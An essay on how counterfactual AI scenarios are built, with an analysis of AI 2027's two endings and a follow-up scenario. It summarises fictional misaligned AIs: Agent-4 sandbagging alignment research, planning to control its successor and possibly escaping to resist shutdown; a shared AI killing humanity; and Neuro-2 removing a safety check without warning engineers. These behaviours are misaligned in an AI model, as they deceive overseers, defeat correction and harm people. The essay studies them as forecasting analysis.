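# Constructing Counterfactual AI Scenarios: Choosing What to Change and Explaining Why Outcomes Differ

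## What a scenario changes, holds fixed and derives

A counterfactual AI scenario takes an earlier account of how artificial intelligence might develop, changes a few assumptions and works out what follows. Forecasters write such scenarios as stories with dated events, economists change a number in a model and run it again, and wargame designers replay the same opening under a new condition. Readers are meant to learn from the difference between the two outcomes. If the story ends well with a certain law and badly without it, the law may have made the difference, but so may something else the writer changed along the way.

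Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, describes counterfactuals as "what if" statements, usually about the past. The paper holds that they differ only in degree from ordinary historical explanation, because anyone who claims that x caused y also assumes that y would not have happened without x. Some of its examples concern the future. For example, before the year 2000, New York City tested how its agencies would cope with mass computer failures. Officials were confident that the failures would not happen, but ran the tests anyway to gather data.

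A historian who imagines Europe without the First World War can compare that world with recorded history, whereas someone comparing two AI scenarios has to invent both, including how they end. The comparison can show what follows from certain assumptions, given the writer's beliefs about how companies, governments and machines behave, but it is only as reliable as the evidence for those beliefs.

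### The parts of a comparison

In one invented example, a published scenario describes a company named Alder that leads the field, with its only serious rival, Birch, nine months behind. In 2029 Alder finishes a powerful new model with a hidden flaw. The model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Because Alder is in no hurry, it tests the model for six months, finds the flaw and repairs it. A second writer then asks what would have happened if Birch had caught up.

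The first scenario is the baseline, against which the writer compares the second. It need not be the most likely future. The gap between the companies is the independent variable, the assumption that the writer deliberately changes to see what follows. The writer holds other things constant, such as the quality of the testing tools and the supply of chips, so that they cannot explain a difference in outcome. In the second scenario, Alder's managers see that Birch is level with them, cut the testing to two weeks and release the model with its flaw intact. The shorter test is a downstream consequence, because the writer derives it from the closed gap rather than assuming it separately.

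Suppose the second writer also gives Alder a new, impatient chief executive to create a quarrel in the boardroom scene. This is a minor assumption, meaning that it differs from the baseline but the writer does not present it as the subject of the comparison. A minor assumption may still have a large effect.

When two scenarios share a past, the branch point is the event at which they separate. Here it might be the week in 2028 when Birch's engineers find a cheaper way to train models. The choice of event matters because Birch could catch up in several ways, each with side effects. If Birch stole Alder's model, then Alder's security was poor and a government may step in. If Birch bought more chips, it must have had richer investors years earlier. If Alder had a setback, the dangerous model arrives later. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, gives an everyday example, asking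 whether Virmajoki would have eaten bread for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. The answer is yes if the children had finished the oatmeal, but not if nobody had gone to the shop, because then there would have been no bread either. Virmajoki advises making the change in a way that has no effect of its own on the outcome. On this view, it is a mistake to replace the question "what if X had been different?" with a question about the most likely circumstances in which X would have been different.

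The writer must also decide which effects of the change to allow. The writer could let a close rival lead Alder to shorten its tests, or hold the tests fixed to see what effects the rival has in other ways, such as by poaching staff. Virmajoki notes that on the western front of the First World War, every offensive met a counter-move and the positions stayed the same. A historian who rules out the counter-move is asking a different question from one who allows it. Virmajoki finds no general rule for preferring either question and asks only that the writer specify which one they are asking.

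### Three kinds of baseline

Some writers use the future they think most probable as the baseline and then change part of it. The advantage is that the comparison starts close to the world people expect to live in. But the baseline then already includes guesses about how people will respond to trouble. If a forecaster expects governments to regulate AI after an accident, the baseline includes that regulation, and a second scenario "with regulation" will differ from it less than a reader would suppose.

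A reference case deliberately leaves out a policy or event so that the difference from it measures the effect of that policy or event. The case can be very unlikely, or even known to be false. Lebow describes how the historian Jay Winter estimated the number of Britons of each age killed by the First World War. Winter used life-insurance records from the previous decade to project what death rates would have been in 1914–18 without a war, then compared them with the actual rates. A Britain at peace in those years was the right baseline for this purpose, even though it never existed.

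The baseline may also be a published story that readers already know. This saves a lot of work, because the second writer can say "as before, except that Birch catches up" and readers will fill in the rest. But the second writer also inherits whatever the first added for the plot, so the result is a finding about that story. A reader who mistakes Alder's nine-month lead for a best guess will read the sequel as a forecast of disaster, even if its writer thinks both versions are improbable.

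The choice of baseline can determine whether an outcome is judged good or bad before any analysis starts. Lebow observes that the Allied victory in 1918 is conventionally seen as good because it kept an expansionist Germany from dominating the continent. From the standpoint of Polish Jews, it was a disaster, since a victorious Germany would almost certainly have had no Hitler and no Holocaust. The wording of a question can also affect judgments. Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked foreign-policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 became inevitable, and when every more violent end became impossible. Logically, the two answers should be the same, but the experts saw substantially more room for chance when they thought about the violent alternatives.

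### Why writers change so few things

If a scenario has *n* assumptions that can each go one of two ways, there are 2ⁿ possible worlds. Five assumptions give 32 and ten give 1,024. Writing a story for each of the 32 is impractical, so writers choose a few. If a writer chooses two that differ in all five assumptions, the reader learns only that the five changes together go with a different ending, not which of them mattered. Any one of the changes, or any combination of them, might have been enough, which leaves 31 candidates.

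Changing one assumption at a time resembles what the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill named the Method of Difference, which compares two cases alike in every respect but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that one. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, asks how imagined cases relate to this method and notes that scholars with only a handful of real cases routinely test a causal claim by imagining a case without the supposed cause, though the standing of this procedure is unclear. A scenario writer can at least make the imagined case match the baseline more closely than any real case would. The approach takes *n* + 1 scenarios for *n* assumptions, so five assumptions need six scenarios, which is a manageable number.

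It can still mislead. Return to Alder, and suppose that the flaw comes to light only after two months of testing.

| | Patient chief executive | Impatient chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| **Birch nine months behind** | Six months of testing; flaw found | Four months of testing; flaw found |
| **Birch level with Alder** | Three months of testing; flaw found | Two weeks of testing; flaw missed |

Neither change does any harm alone, but together they produce the disaster. An interaction is the part of a difference in outcome that appears only when two or more assumptions change together. Attribution means assigning a difference in outcome, or a share of it, to a particular changed assumption. The second writer, who published only the bottom right-hand cell and announced only the rival, attributed to Birch alone a disaster that Birch and the chief executive caused jointly. These four cells already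 show the basic difficulty of attribution. Economists can put numbers on each assumption's share, and in wargames chance alone may make two runs differ.

### What else may change

No writer changes exactly one thing, because changing one assumption affects related ones. Philosophers have asked which of the related assumptions can be held fixed since at least 1947, when Nelson Goodman raised the question using the example of a match. "If the match had been scratched, it would have lit" seems true, given that the match was well made and dry and that such matches light when scratched. But the match did not in fact light. Someone who holds that fact fixed instead of the dryness can use the same law to conclude that if the match had been scratched, it would have been wet.

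Goodman, as Chateaubriand (2011) reconstructs his argument, saw that "the match did not light" is logically compatible with the match being scratched but would not have remained true if someone had scratched it. He therefore required more than compatibility. A fact S is cotenable with a supposition A when it is not the case that S would be false if A were true. Chateaubriand calls this obviously circular, and it is, because the reasoner must judge one counterfactual before judging another. It therefore fails as a definition, but a scenario writer can still use it to check each fact carried over from the baseline. "The testing tools are as good as before" passes the check, but "Alder feels no pressure to hurry" fails because Birch has caught up.

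The best-known historical failure of cotenability concerns railroads. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railroads, partly because people would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars early would almost certainly have built railroads as well. Virmajoki thinks such objections can go too far. A bacterial culture doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If the third count had been 8,000, there would clearly have been 16,000 an hour later, even though the doubling rule makes 8,000 impossible at that point. Virmajoki therefore thinks we should change only the one fact and keep our theories as they are. That seems right for the bacteria, but it does not answer Elster's objection.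 A scenario that removes railroads in 1830 but keeps the incentives to invent would have to remove them again every year, because those incentives would lead people to build railroads too.

In the 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, David Lewis proposed that "if A were the case, then C" is true when C holds in the closest worlds in which A holds, as Schwarz summarizes the rule in *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin*. The closest worlds are those most similar overall to the actual world. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, adds a recipe that works for most everyday cases and is close to what scenario writers do. The recipe is to change the present no more than the supposition requires, join it smoothly to the actual past, and let events run on under the actual laws.

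Joining the changed present smoothly to the past requires a short transition. A match that lies a foot from the striking surface cannot be struck in the same instant, and Birch cannot be nine months behind on Monday and level on Tuesday. Apart from that transition, the past stays as it was. For ordinary purposes, Lewis sets aside what he calls back-tracking arguments, which reason from a changed present to a changed past. An example is arguing that if Birch is level, it must have had richer investors all along, so Alder would have noticed years ago. A scenario keeps the baseline's world fixed up to the branch point, whether or not anyone believes in that baseline.

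*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) turned such ideas into six working criteria for historians and political scientists, which Virmajoki goes through one by one. The writer should name the supposed cause and effect clearly, and alter one cause at a time. The principles that connect the two should be cotenable with the supposition and with each other. They should also agree with well-established theory and statistical regularities, and have implications that someone can test against further observations. Under the minimal-rewrite rule, the writer should alter as few well-established historical facts as possible, so a scenario may give Napoleon better weather but not missiles.

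Lebow traces the rule to the sociologist Max Weber, who reasoned that the more one disturbs people's values, goals and circumstances, the harder their behavior is to predict. Arithmetic also supports the rule. Lebow imagines that Mozart lives to sixty-five and founds a style that holds back romanticism, and with it nationalism, so that Europe escapes both world wars. If this chain has five steps and each has an even chance, the probability of the whole chain is about 3 percent. With eight steps, the probability is below half a percent.

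### When a small change will not stay small

Cotenability and minimal rewriting are in tension, as one of Lebow's cases shows. Richard Nixon lost the 1960 presidential election by a very narrow margin, so a scenario in which he wins needs to change only a few votes. One could sensibly infer that in October 1962 he would have bombed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba instead of choosing a blockade, as John F. Kennedy did. Nixon was more hawkish, and he would not have had Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, to argue for restraint.

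The assumption that Nixon was more hawkish gives a reason to expect bombing in the 1962 missile crisis, but it also undermines the scenario. A more hawkish president might well have sent American forces to save the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. Had they overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to receive the missiles. A scenario that changes only the president and keeps the crisis is therefore hardly coherent, since that change might have prevented the crisis. Stipulating that Nixon stays out of the Bay of Pigs could preserve the crisis, but this is a second change, and his restraint in 1961 would weaken the reason to expect bombing in 1962. Lebow concludes that surgical counterfactuals "are no more realistic than surgical air strikes."

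Birch has the same problem. If the writer changes only the gap, Alder's investors, engineers and regulators go on acting as though the rival were nine months behind, which is absurd. If the writer lets them all react, the second world soon differs from the first in many ways, and each reaction rests on a judgment that another writer could have made differently. Elster said that a theory must be weak enough to allow the supposition but strong enough to yield a definite conclusion, and that the range between the two is narrow.

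Writers are probably inclined toward the longer list. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) reports three user studies of what people do when new information contradicts their beliefs. Participants tended to look for an explanation of the conflict, and when they had one, they gave up more of their earlier beliefs than consistency required. The studies did not involve scenario writing, but a writer who has to explain how Birch caught up is in a similar position, and a good explanation tends to need more changes than simply stating that it did.

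Lebow gives more weight to the nature of the changes than to their number. Several small, realistic changes that lead directly to the outcome can be more plausible than a single unrealistic one. Virmajoki goes further and denies that the minimal-rewrite rule is universal, since a far-fetched change may still show which factors explain an outcome. The rule remains useful when a writer needs real cases for comparison, which far-fetched worlds lack, and when the aim is to show that events could easily have gone otherwise. Both conditions apply to most AI scenarios, so the rule is a sensible default. A writer should depart from it whenever following it would mean holding fixed something that could not have stayed the same.

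### Who measures closeness?

Talk of small changes and close worlds assumes that we can tell which of two worlds is closer to ours, but there is no agreed measure of closeness. The philosopher Kit Fine also used Nixon as an example to show the difficulty. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a holocaust. Yet a world in which he presses it and the signal fails looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Fine argued that, on Lewis's analysis, the holocaust would therefore very likely not follow.

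Lewis replied that offhand impressions of similarity are the wrong ones to use, and ranked the criteria that should replace them. The most important is to avoid large, widespread breaches of natural law. The second is to maximize the region in which the two worlds match perfectly, and the third is to avoid even small breaches. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. The world where the signal dies needs an extra small miracle but gains only approximate resemblance to ours, because Nixon's fingerprint is still on the button and the wire is slightly warm. The world where the nuclear holocaust happens therefore counts as closer. Lewis considers the remaining vagueness a virtue, since different contexts call for different standards.

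The reply answers Fine, but Lewis arrives at the ranking by asking which standards give the right verdicts on counterfactuals that people already accept, so it offers little help with one that they dispute. Lewis also intended his analysis to make later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues from the physics of irreversible processes that it fails to do this in many ordinary cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attempts to use similarity to decide whether particular counterfactuals are true have drawn intense criticism, and some newer accounts use explicit causal models instead.

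Scenario writers don't need a universal measure of similarity if they publish a list of what they kept fixed. Readers who disagree about whether Birch's world is "close" to Alder's can then examine a specific assumption, such as "regulators do not react." Lewis gives approximate similarity in particular facts the lowest priority, and that ranking also suits scenarios. A writer who bends the second story back toward the baseline's ending, just so the two look alike, is adding an unexplained event, like the signal that dies in the wire.

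### Four questions for any pair of scenarios

1. **Is the change stated?** The second writer announced that Birch catches up, which is a start. The way in which it catches up belongs to the statement too, since theft and a cheaper training method lead to different worlds.

2. **Is the change cotenable with what the writer holds fixed?** Testing tools of the same quality could survive a closer race. An unchanged government might not, particularly if Birch got level by stealing.

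3. **Are the other differences derived or assumed?** The shorter test has a derivation, from rivalry through the fear of losing customers to an earlier release, and a reader can dispute any step of it. The impatient chief executive has none. Nothing about Birch's progress put that person in the job.

4. **Would the outcome survive if one change were undone?** Bring back the patient chief executive, leave Birch level, and Alder tests for three months and finds the flaw. The second writer's ending does not survive, and nobody could have known that from the two published stories, because it takes a third to find out.

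## AI 2027: one story with two endings

In April 2025 a new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story follows a fictional American company until October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against it. Depending on the vote, the story ends either with nearly everyone dead by the middle of 2030 or with people settling the solar system.

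The story reached a wide audience, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. Because the two endings share the same events up to the vote, readers will naturally conclude that the vote caused the different outcomes. Whether it did depends on what else changes after the vote, and on the authors' reasons for those changes.

### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending, without aiming for any particular one. They threw the draft away and started again many times. According to the web edition, they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing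 games about the development of advanced AI) and on comments from more than 100 people.

They reached the "race" ending this way. They wrote the "slowdown" ending afterwards, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome "starting from roughly the same premises." According to a note at the branch point, they wrote what seemed most plausible to them for the race ending, and for the slowdown ending they asked what would most likely lead from the same point to humans remaining in control.

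AI 2027 worked forward to its first ending, but chose the second in advance and looked for the most likely route to it. This is a legitimate way to write a scenario, but it makes it harder to tell why the outcomes differ. An event in the slowdown ending may be there because the vote makes it likely, or because the scenario could not reach a good outcome without it.

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work. Their median estimates were later, and they have since revised them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario."

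### The story up to the vote

The fictional company, OpenBrain, trains AIs to speed up its own research. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's model Agent-2 and gives it to the leading Chinese company, DeepCent. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, writes code better than any human. It also stops reasoning in English and uses long lists of numbers that people cannot read. By September OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent and has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

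Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, that training could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 is supposed to build a successor, Agent-5, that follows OpenBrain's written rules, but it plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead.

The company's safety researchers receive several pieces of evidence against Agent-4. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, meaning research into giving AIs the goals their developers intend. Noise would normally make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately doing the work badly. Probes that read a model's internal activity also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks.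 In separate experiments with deliberately misaligned models, the researchers find that their methods would not reliably detect or remove such scheming. However, probes give false alarms, and nobody has direct proof of sabotage.

The researchers set out their case in a memo and ask the company to stop using Agent-4 until they know more. Managers hesitate because they are competing with DeepCent. In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. The worried researchers ask the committee to halt all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give away the American lead. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed with extra safety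 training and better monitoring.

In the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, so only two of the ten members vote differently. It would be hard to follow the minimal-rewrite rule more closely. The change is similar to the few votes that would have made Nixon president in 1960. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears, but the pressure and the evidence are the same in the race ending, so nothing explains why the two members vote differently. That seems acceptable for such a close vote, since either result is believable without further changes to the past.

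In the past that both endings share, people are lucky to notice signs that Agent-4 is scheming. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "very plausible" that nobody would catch the scheming, given that Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman. Without the warning signs, there would be no memo and no vote. The two endings can therefore show only what a decision does once people have a warning to act on.

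### What follows each vote

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of the committee and then the government, and the government gives it a growing role in the economy and the military. China offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, but the President refuses. Both countries build robot factories and new weapons. In 2029 they agree to replace their AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the misaligned AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

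After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work. Unable to coordinate their stories, the copies contradict one another, and a new lie detector helps expose them. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in readable English. It uses Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which is aligned. Increasingly capable models follow, leading to the superintelligent Safer-4 in April 2028. That July, Safer-4 negotiates a treaty with DeepCent's AI. By 2030 the Chinese government has fallen in a bloodless coup, and a world government under obvious American control is forming.

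### Which differences come from the vote?

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Derived or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company decision** | Quick fixes; Agent-4 stays in use | Agent-4 restricted, investigated and shut down | The vote is the independent variable; the investigation's success is partly assumed |
| **Compute** | 20% of the world's AI computing power before the vote; no merger in the text | 50% after a merger with rivals | Need for a merger derived; rivals' cooperation assumed |
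| **Alignment work** | Fails; Agent-5 serves Agent-4 | Succeeds by January 2028 | Serious attempt derived; success assumed |
| **Government action** | President rejects a pause; officials come to rely on Agent-5 | President merges the companies; committee allows a mostly fair election | Merger policy partly derived; restraint with power assumed |
| **Deal with China** | 2029, between two misaligned AIs | July 2028, between an aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one | Mostly derived from the alignment and compute rows |

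The alignment row matters most. A vote to slow down explains why OpenBrain hires more researchers, questions Agent-4 and accepts a less capable replacement, Safer-1, which speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but because people can read its reasoning, they can try different training methods and see which goals result. The improved training might, for example, include debates between AIs or devote 40 percent of the training budget to alignment instead of 1 percent. All of this follows reasonably well from the decision, but the decision doesn't explain why the improved training works within about three months.

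In a closing note to the web edition, the AI Futures Project acknowledges this, stating that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and relies on a combination that includes luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles." In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the project also reconsiders how easily OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

The race ending gives some reason to doubt that this optimism is a second change hidden behind the vote. Alignment is solved there too, when Agent-4 works out how to give Agent-5 the goals Agent-4 wants. According to a footnote, people could have understood some of Agent-4's research if it had explained itself clearly. The problem may therefore be equally solvable in both endings, with humans making use of this only after the vote to slow down. If so, the vote does make the difference within the story,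 but only because alignment is that easy.

In the previous section's terms, this would be an interaction, because the slowdown produces a good outcome only if the problem is solvable. If the problem were harder, the same vote might merely let DeepCent's misaligned AI get ahead. AI 2027 doesn't include an ending in which OpenBrain slows down and the research fails, so comparing its two endings can't show how much a slowdown would help with a harder problem.

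Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, raises a similar difficulty. OpenBrain loses its lead while rebuilding its models, and by December 2027 DeepCent has caught up. By then the President has used the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry, to shut down five rival AI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's compute rises from twice DeepCent's to five times, and it slowly regains the lead. The slowdown creates the need for this merger, and officials had already drafted the plan in August. But the rival executives also agree to token payments and bring no lawsuits. An earlier footnote warns that the takeover would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if they resisted.

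The race ending does not specify whether a merger takes place. Kokotajlo later wrote that he imagines one would, in which case the endings differ less in compute than the text suggests. It remains unknown what the slowdown would achieve without the merger.

Government action differs less between the two endings than the outcomes do. The President is a hawk in both. He rejects a treaty in one and chooses a strategy with the slogan "We win, they lose" in the other. In the slowdown ending, the committee also gives both parties' election campaigns equal access to its AI, partly out of idealism and partly for fear of whistleblowers. The October vote doesn't guarantee this. Equal access affects who governs the future more than whether humans survive, but it is part of what makes the ending hopeful.

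The deal with China is the best-controlled part of the comparison. In both endings, DeepCent's AI is misaligned, and the two countries' AIs design a common successor and hide the real bargain behind a public treaty. The main difference is whether the American AI is aligned with its developers. The terms also depend on power. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space because its side is stronger. The deal therefore mostly reflects the assumptions about alignment and compute, and has little independent effect on how the endings differ.

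AI 2027 describes the economy of 2028 in almost the same words in both endings, with the name of the AI changed. In both, output soars and people who lose their jobs are happy to be replaced, so someone living through that year could not tell from the economy which ending they were in.

### A forecast, with an invitation to disagree

AI 2027 states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that neither ending is a recommendation. Its authors think the vote to slow down is better than the vote to race, but they do not endorse many of the later choices in either branch. The slowdown ending is therefore less a plan than a conditional forecast of how people who reached that vote might still avoid disaster.

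The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page also offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast. It lists three earlier scenarios that would have qualified: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. Since these already existed, a winning entry evidently did not have to branch off from *AI 2027*. Elsewhere the authors invite readers to branch off wherever the story first seems wrong. Branching is more useful for comparison, because the writer has to identify the first point of disagreement and can leave everything before it unchanged.

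### Is so detailed a story too improbable?

Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true in full, but it can make the story feel more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In one of their experiments, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although the combined event cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. The invasion presumably made the suspension easier to imagine.

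*AI 2027* includes a theft, a leak, a vote and dozens of other events. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of each step, as in Lebow's chain of events about Mozart. Even if there were only twenty steps, each 90 percent likely, the chance of all of them happening would be about 12 percent. *AI 2027* replies that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and that it chose to be concrete "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures." Writing out a full path forced its authors to notice questions that an abstract argument would have skipped, and it lets others check later who was right.

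That is a good defense of writing the story, but it is less helpful to someone who wants the probability of AI takeover. They need to add up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it, and one vivid path doesn't show how large the total is.

The objection has less force against the comparison between the endings. Both share the same unlikely past, so its improbability cancels out, leaving only the chance of each outcome given the vote. The slowdown ending depends on a run of favorable events that *AI 2027* attributes partly to luck. The race ending also has doubtful steps, and the scenario's most prominent critic concentrated on those.

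### Would defenses stand still?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that biological weapons would not wipe out humanity as neatly as they do in the race ending. He accepts the story's technology for the sake of argument, including cures for cancer and aging by 2029 even in the bad ending. But he points out that the leading AI gains enormous destructive power while everyone else's defenses barely improve. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters. He therefore asks what would happen if both sides had such powers.

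This is a complaint about cotenability. Today's defenses are logically compatible with superhuman weapons, but they might not remain in place in a world with the technology to build those weapons.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, denies the contradiction. He agrees that amazing technologies appear in 2028 and 2029, but believes that OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs would develop almost all of them. By then these companies would have absorbed, partnered with or crushed their competitors. Since both AIs are misaligned, they would sabotage any defense that threatened their plans. On this account, the lack of defenses results from concentrated power.

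Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin repairs the story, but with material that was not in it. He says that the authors had not addressed the point "one way or another" and describes the absorption of rivals as his own picture of events. The reply also relies on a merger in the race ending, so anyone who accepts it can no longer treat the merger as something that happens only after a slowdown.

Kokotajlo concedes that reality will probably be messier than a single clean attack and that a later arrival of superintelligence would leave more time for defenses. But he thinks that a six-month lead would probably be too much for a friendly AI to overcome, and that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson, commenting below the reply, doubts that a six-month lead would be too much, because rolling out physical infrastructure takes years and a defender six months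 behind might still be in time. He also suggests asking human experts to list promising defenses and becoming suspicious if the AI has left out the best ones. Kokotajlo answers that a few employees might well be suspicious but could not persuade enough others.

The disagreement is therefore about how many capable and trustworthy AIs exist in 2028, and a story can vary that number. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write such a version in about five pages, with one page on early preparations, one on the branch point and the rest on how the misaligned AIs fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defensive tools before OpenBrain's AI can interfere. A reader took up the idea, and shanzson's *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline* offers a version inspired by Buterin's argument.

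## Competing AIs: a scenario with two declared changes

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another story set in the world of *AI 2027*. Steven Veld wrote it during a training program for AI safety researchers, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped choose the events. The story again follows the company OpenBrain and its misaligned model Agent-4. Humanity survives but keeps only a quarter of the resources in outer space, and two misaligned AIs get the rest.

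Veld's scenario lists its changes from *AI 2027*, unlike that story's own two endings. The two main changes, which Veld calls "independent variables," are that OpenBrain's strongest American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, are only one month behind, and that Agent-4 resists shutdown. Three minor assumptions also differ: alignment is slightly easier, the US government reacts somewhat more competently, and AIs' powers of persuasion play a larger role. The dates are unchanged. Veld holds that most of the divergence from *AI 2027* comes from working out the consequences of the two main changes, and readers can use the list to check that claim step by step.

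### Why these two changes?

Kokotajlo and colleagues placed the other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Veld saw several companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026 and expected this to continue through 2027. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, had already objected to the lone front-runner. Its *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) described the leading companies as largely within reach of one another.

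The dispute is about whether the leading company's advantage grows once AIs do the research. The original story assumes it does, because the company with the best model can use it to build the next one. *Thoughts on AI 2027* predicts that rivals will keep up, partly because researchers change employers and take ideas with them. Veld's story does not settle the dispute. OpenBrain is one month ahead going into 2027, but its lead is growing by August, much as the original would predict. Elaris overtakes it only when the President gives Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power. The changed variable is therefore the gap at the start, and the later gaps result from events in the story.

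The other change addresses a weakness in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain investigates Agent-4 and shuts it down without a struggle. In a comment published with Veld's story, Kokotajlo admits it is a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies." He thinks Agent-4 would realistically resist somehow, perhaps by escaping from the datacenter.

The original did give a reason for Agent-4's passivity, in a footnote. Kokotajlo and colleagues argued that a misaligned AI would probably stay where it was, because the risk of being caught escaping outweighed the benefits. As long as Agent-4 seemed trustworthy, OpenBrain would let it design its own successor. That reasoning works in September 2027, but not after the committee votes to slow down in October, when Agent-4 has much less trust left to lose. The slowdown ending kept Agent-4 passive after the reason for it had gone, so its passivity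 was not cotenable with the vote, in the sense used in the first section.

Of the two changes, the close race replaces one plausible state of the industry with another, while the resistance corrects a step that Kokotajlo himself now finds unrealistic. Anyone who accepts that correction should also want to see it applied to a world where OpenBrain has a long lead.

Veld also found the method of resistance in the original scenario, *AI 2027*, where American officials worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary. A footnote compares this to Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital and later destroyed it with an army made up mostly of its local enemies.

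### What stays the same

Veld kept the year 2027 because changing too many variables at once "would muddy the analysis." Veld also argues that much of the story would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, because it depends more on takeoff speed than on dates. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability.

The plot supports this with respect to speed. Agent-4 appears in September, and governments sign a treaty by the end of December. China's leading model risks an alliance with Agent-4 because it expects American models to outclass it soon. The two AIs later settle for a deal because waiting would let Elaris's model overtake them. If AI improved over ten years instead of a few months, these pressures would all be weaker, and a year spent manufacturing special chips for the treaty would hardly matter.

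But the date probably matters too. Veld notes that the emergency inspections in the story work only because people had already invested in the technology, and a later crisis would leave more time to make that investment. Kokotajlo made a similar concession to Vitalik Buterin about defenses against biological weapons. Veld wrote the story for only one date, so the claim that another date would give much the same result is a judgment.

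The scenario also holds the chip supply constant, although this is not on the list. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post complained that the story neglects a war over chips, since a country losing the race has reason to destroy the factories. Veld replied that cyberattacks would achieve more for the effort than bombing, and had estimated in a longer draft that cyberattacks would slow AI progress by about 10 percent. Veld considers an attack on Taiwan plausible and had thought of writing a separate scenario about it.

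### From a product race to a treaty

The three American companies are nearly level, so each needs customers and investors to pay for more computing power. In May and June 2027 they therefore start selling agents that can automate much of software engineering and other remote work, and unemployment rises sharply. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses drugs. Neuro-2 makes the program faster by removing a safety check that rarely triggers, and four intensive-care patients die. Its records show that it had identified the risk and did not warn the engineers. After protests in several states, Congress requires the companies to submit their leading models for security evaluations and authorizes $1.5 billion for safety research.

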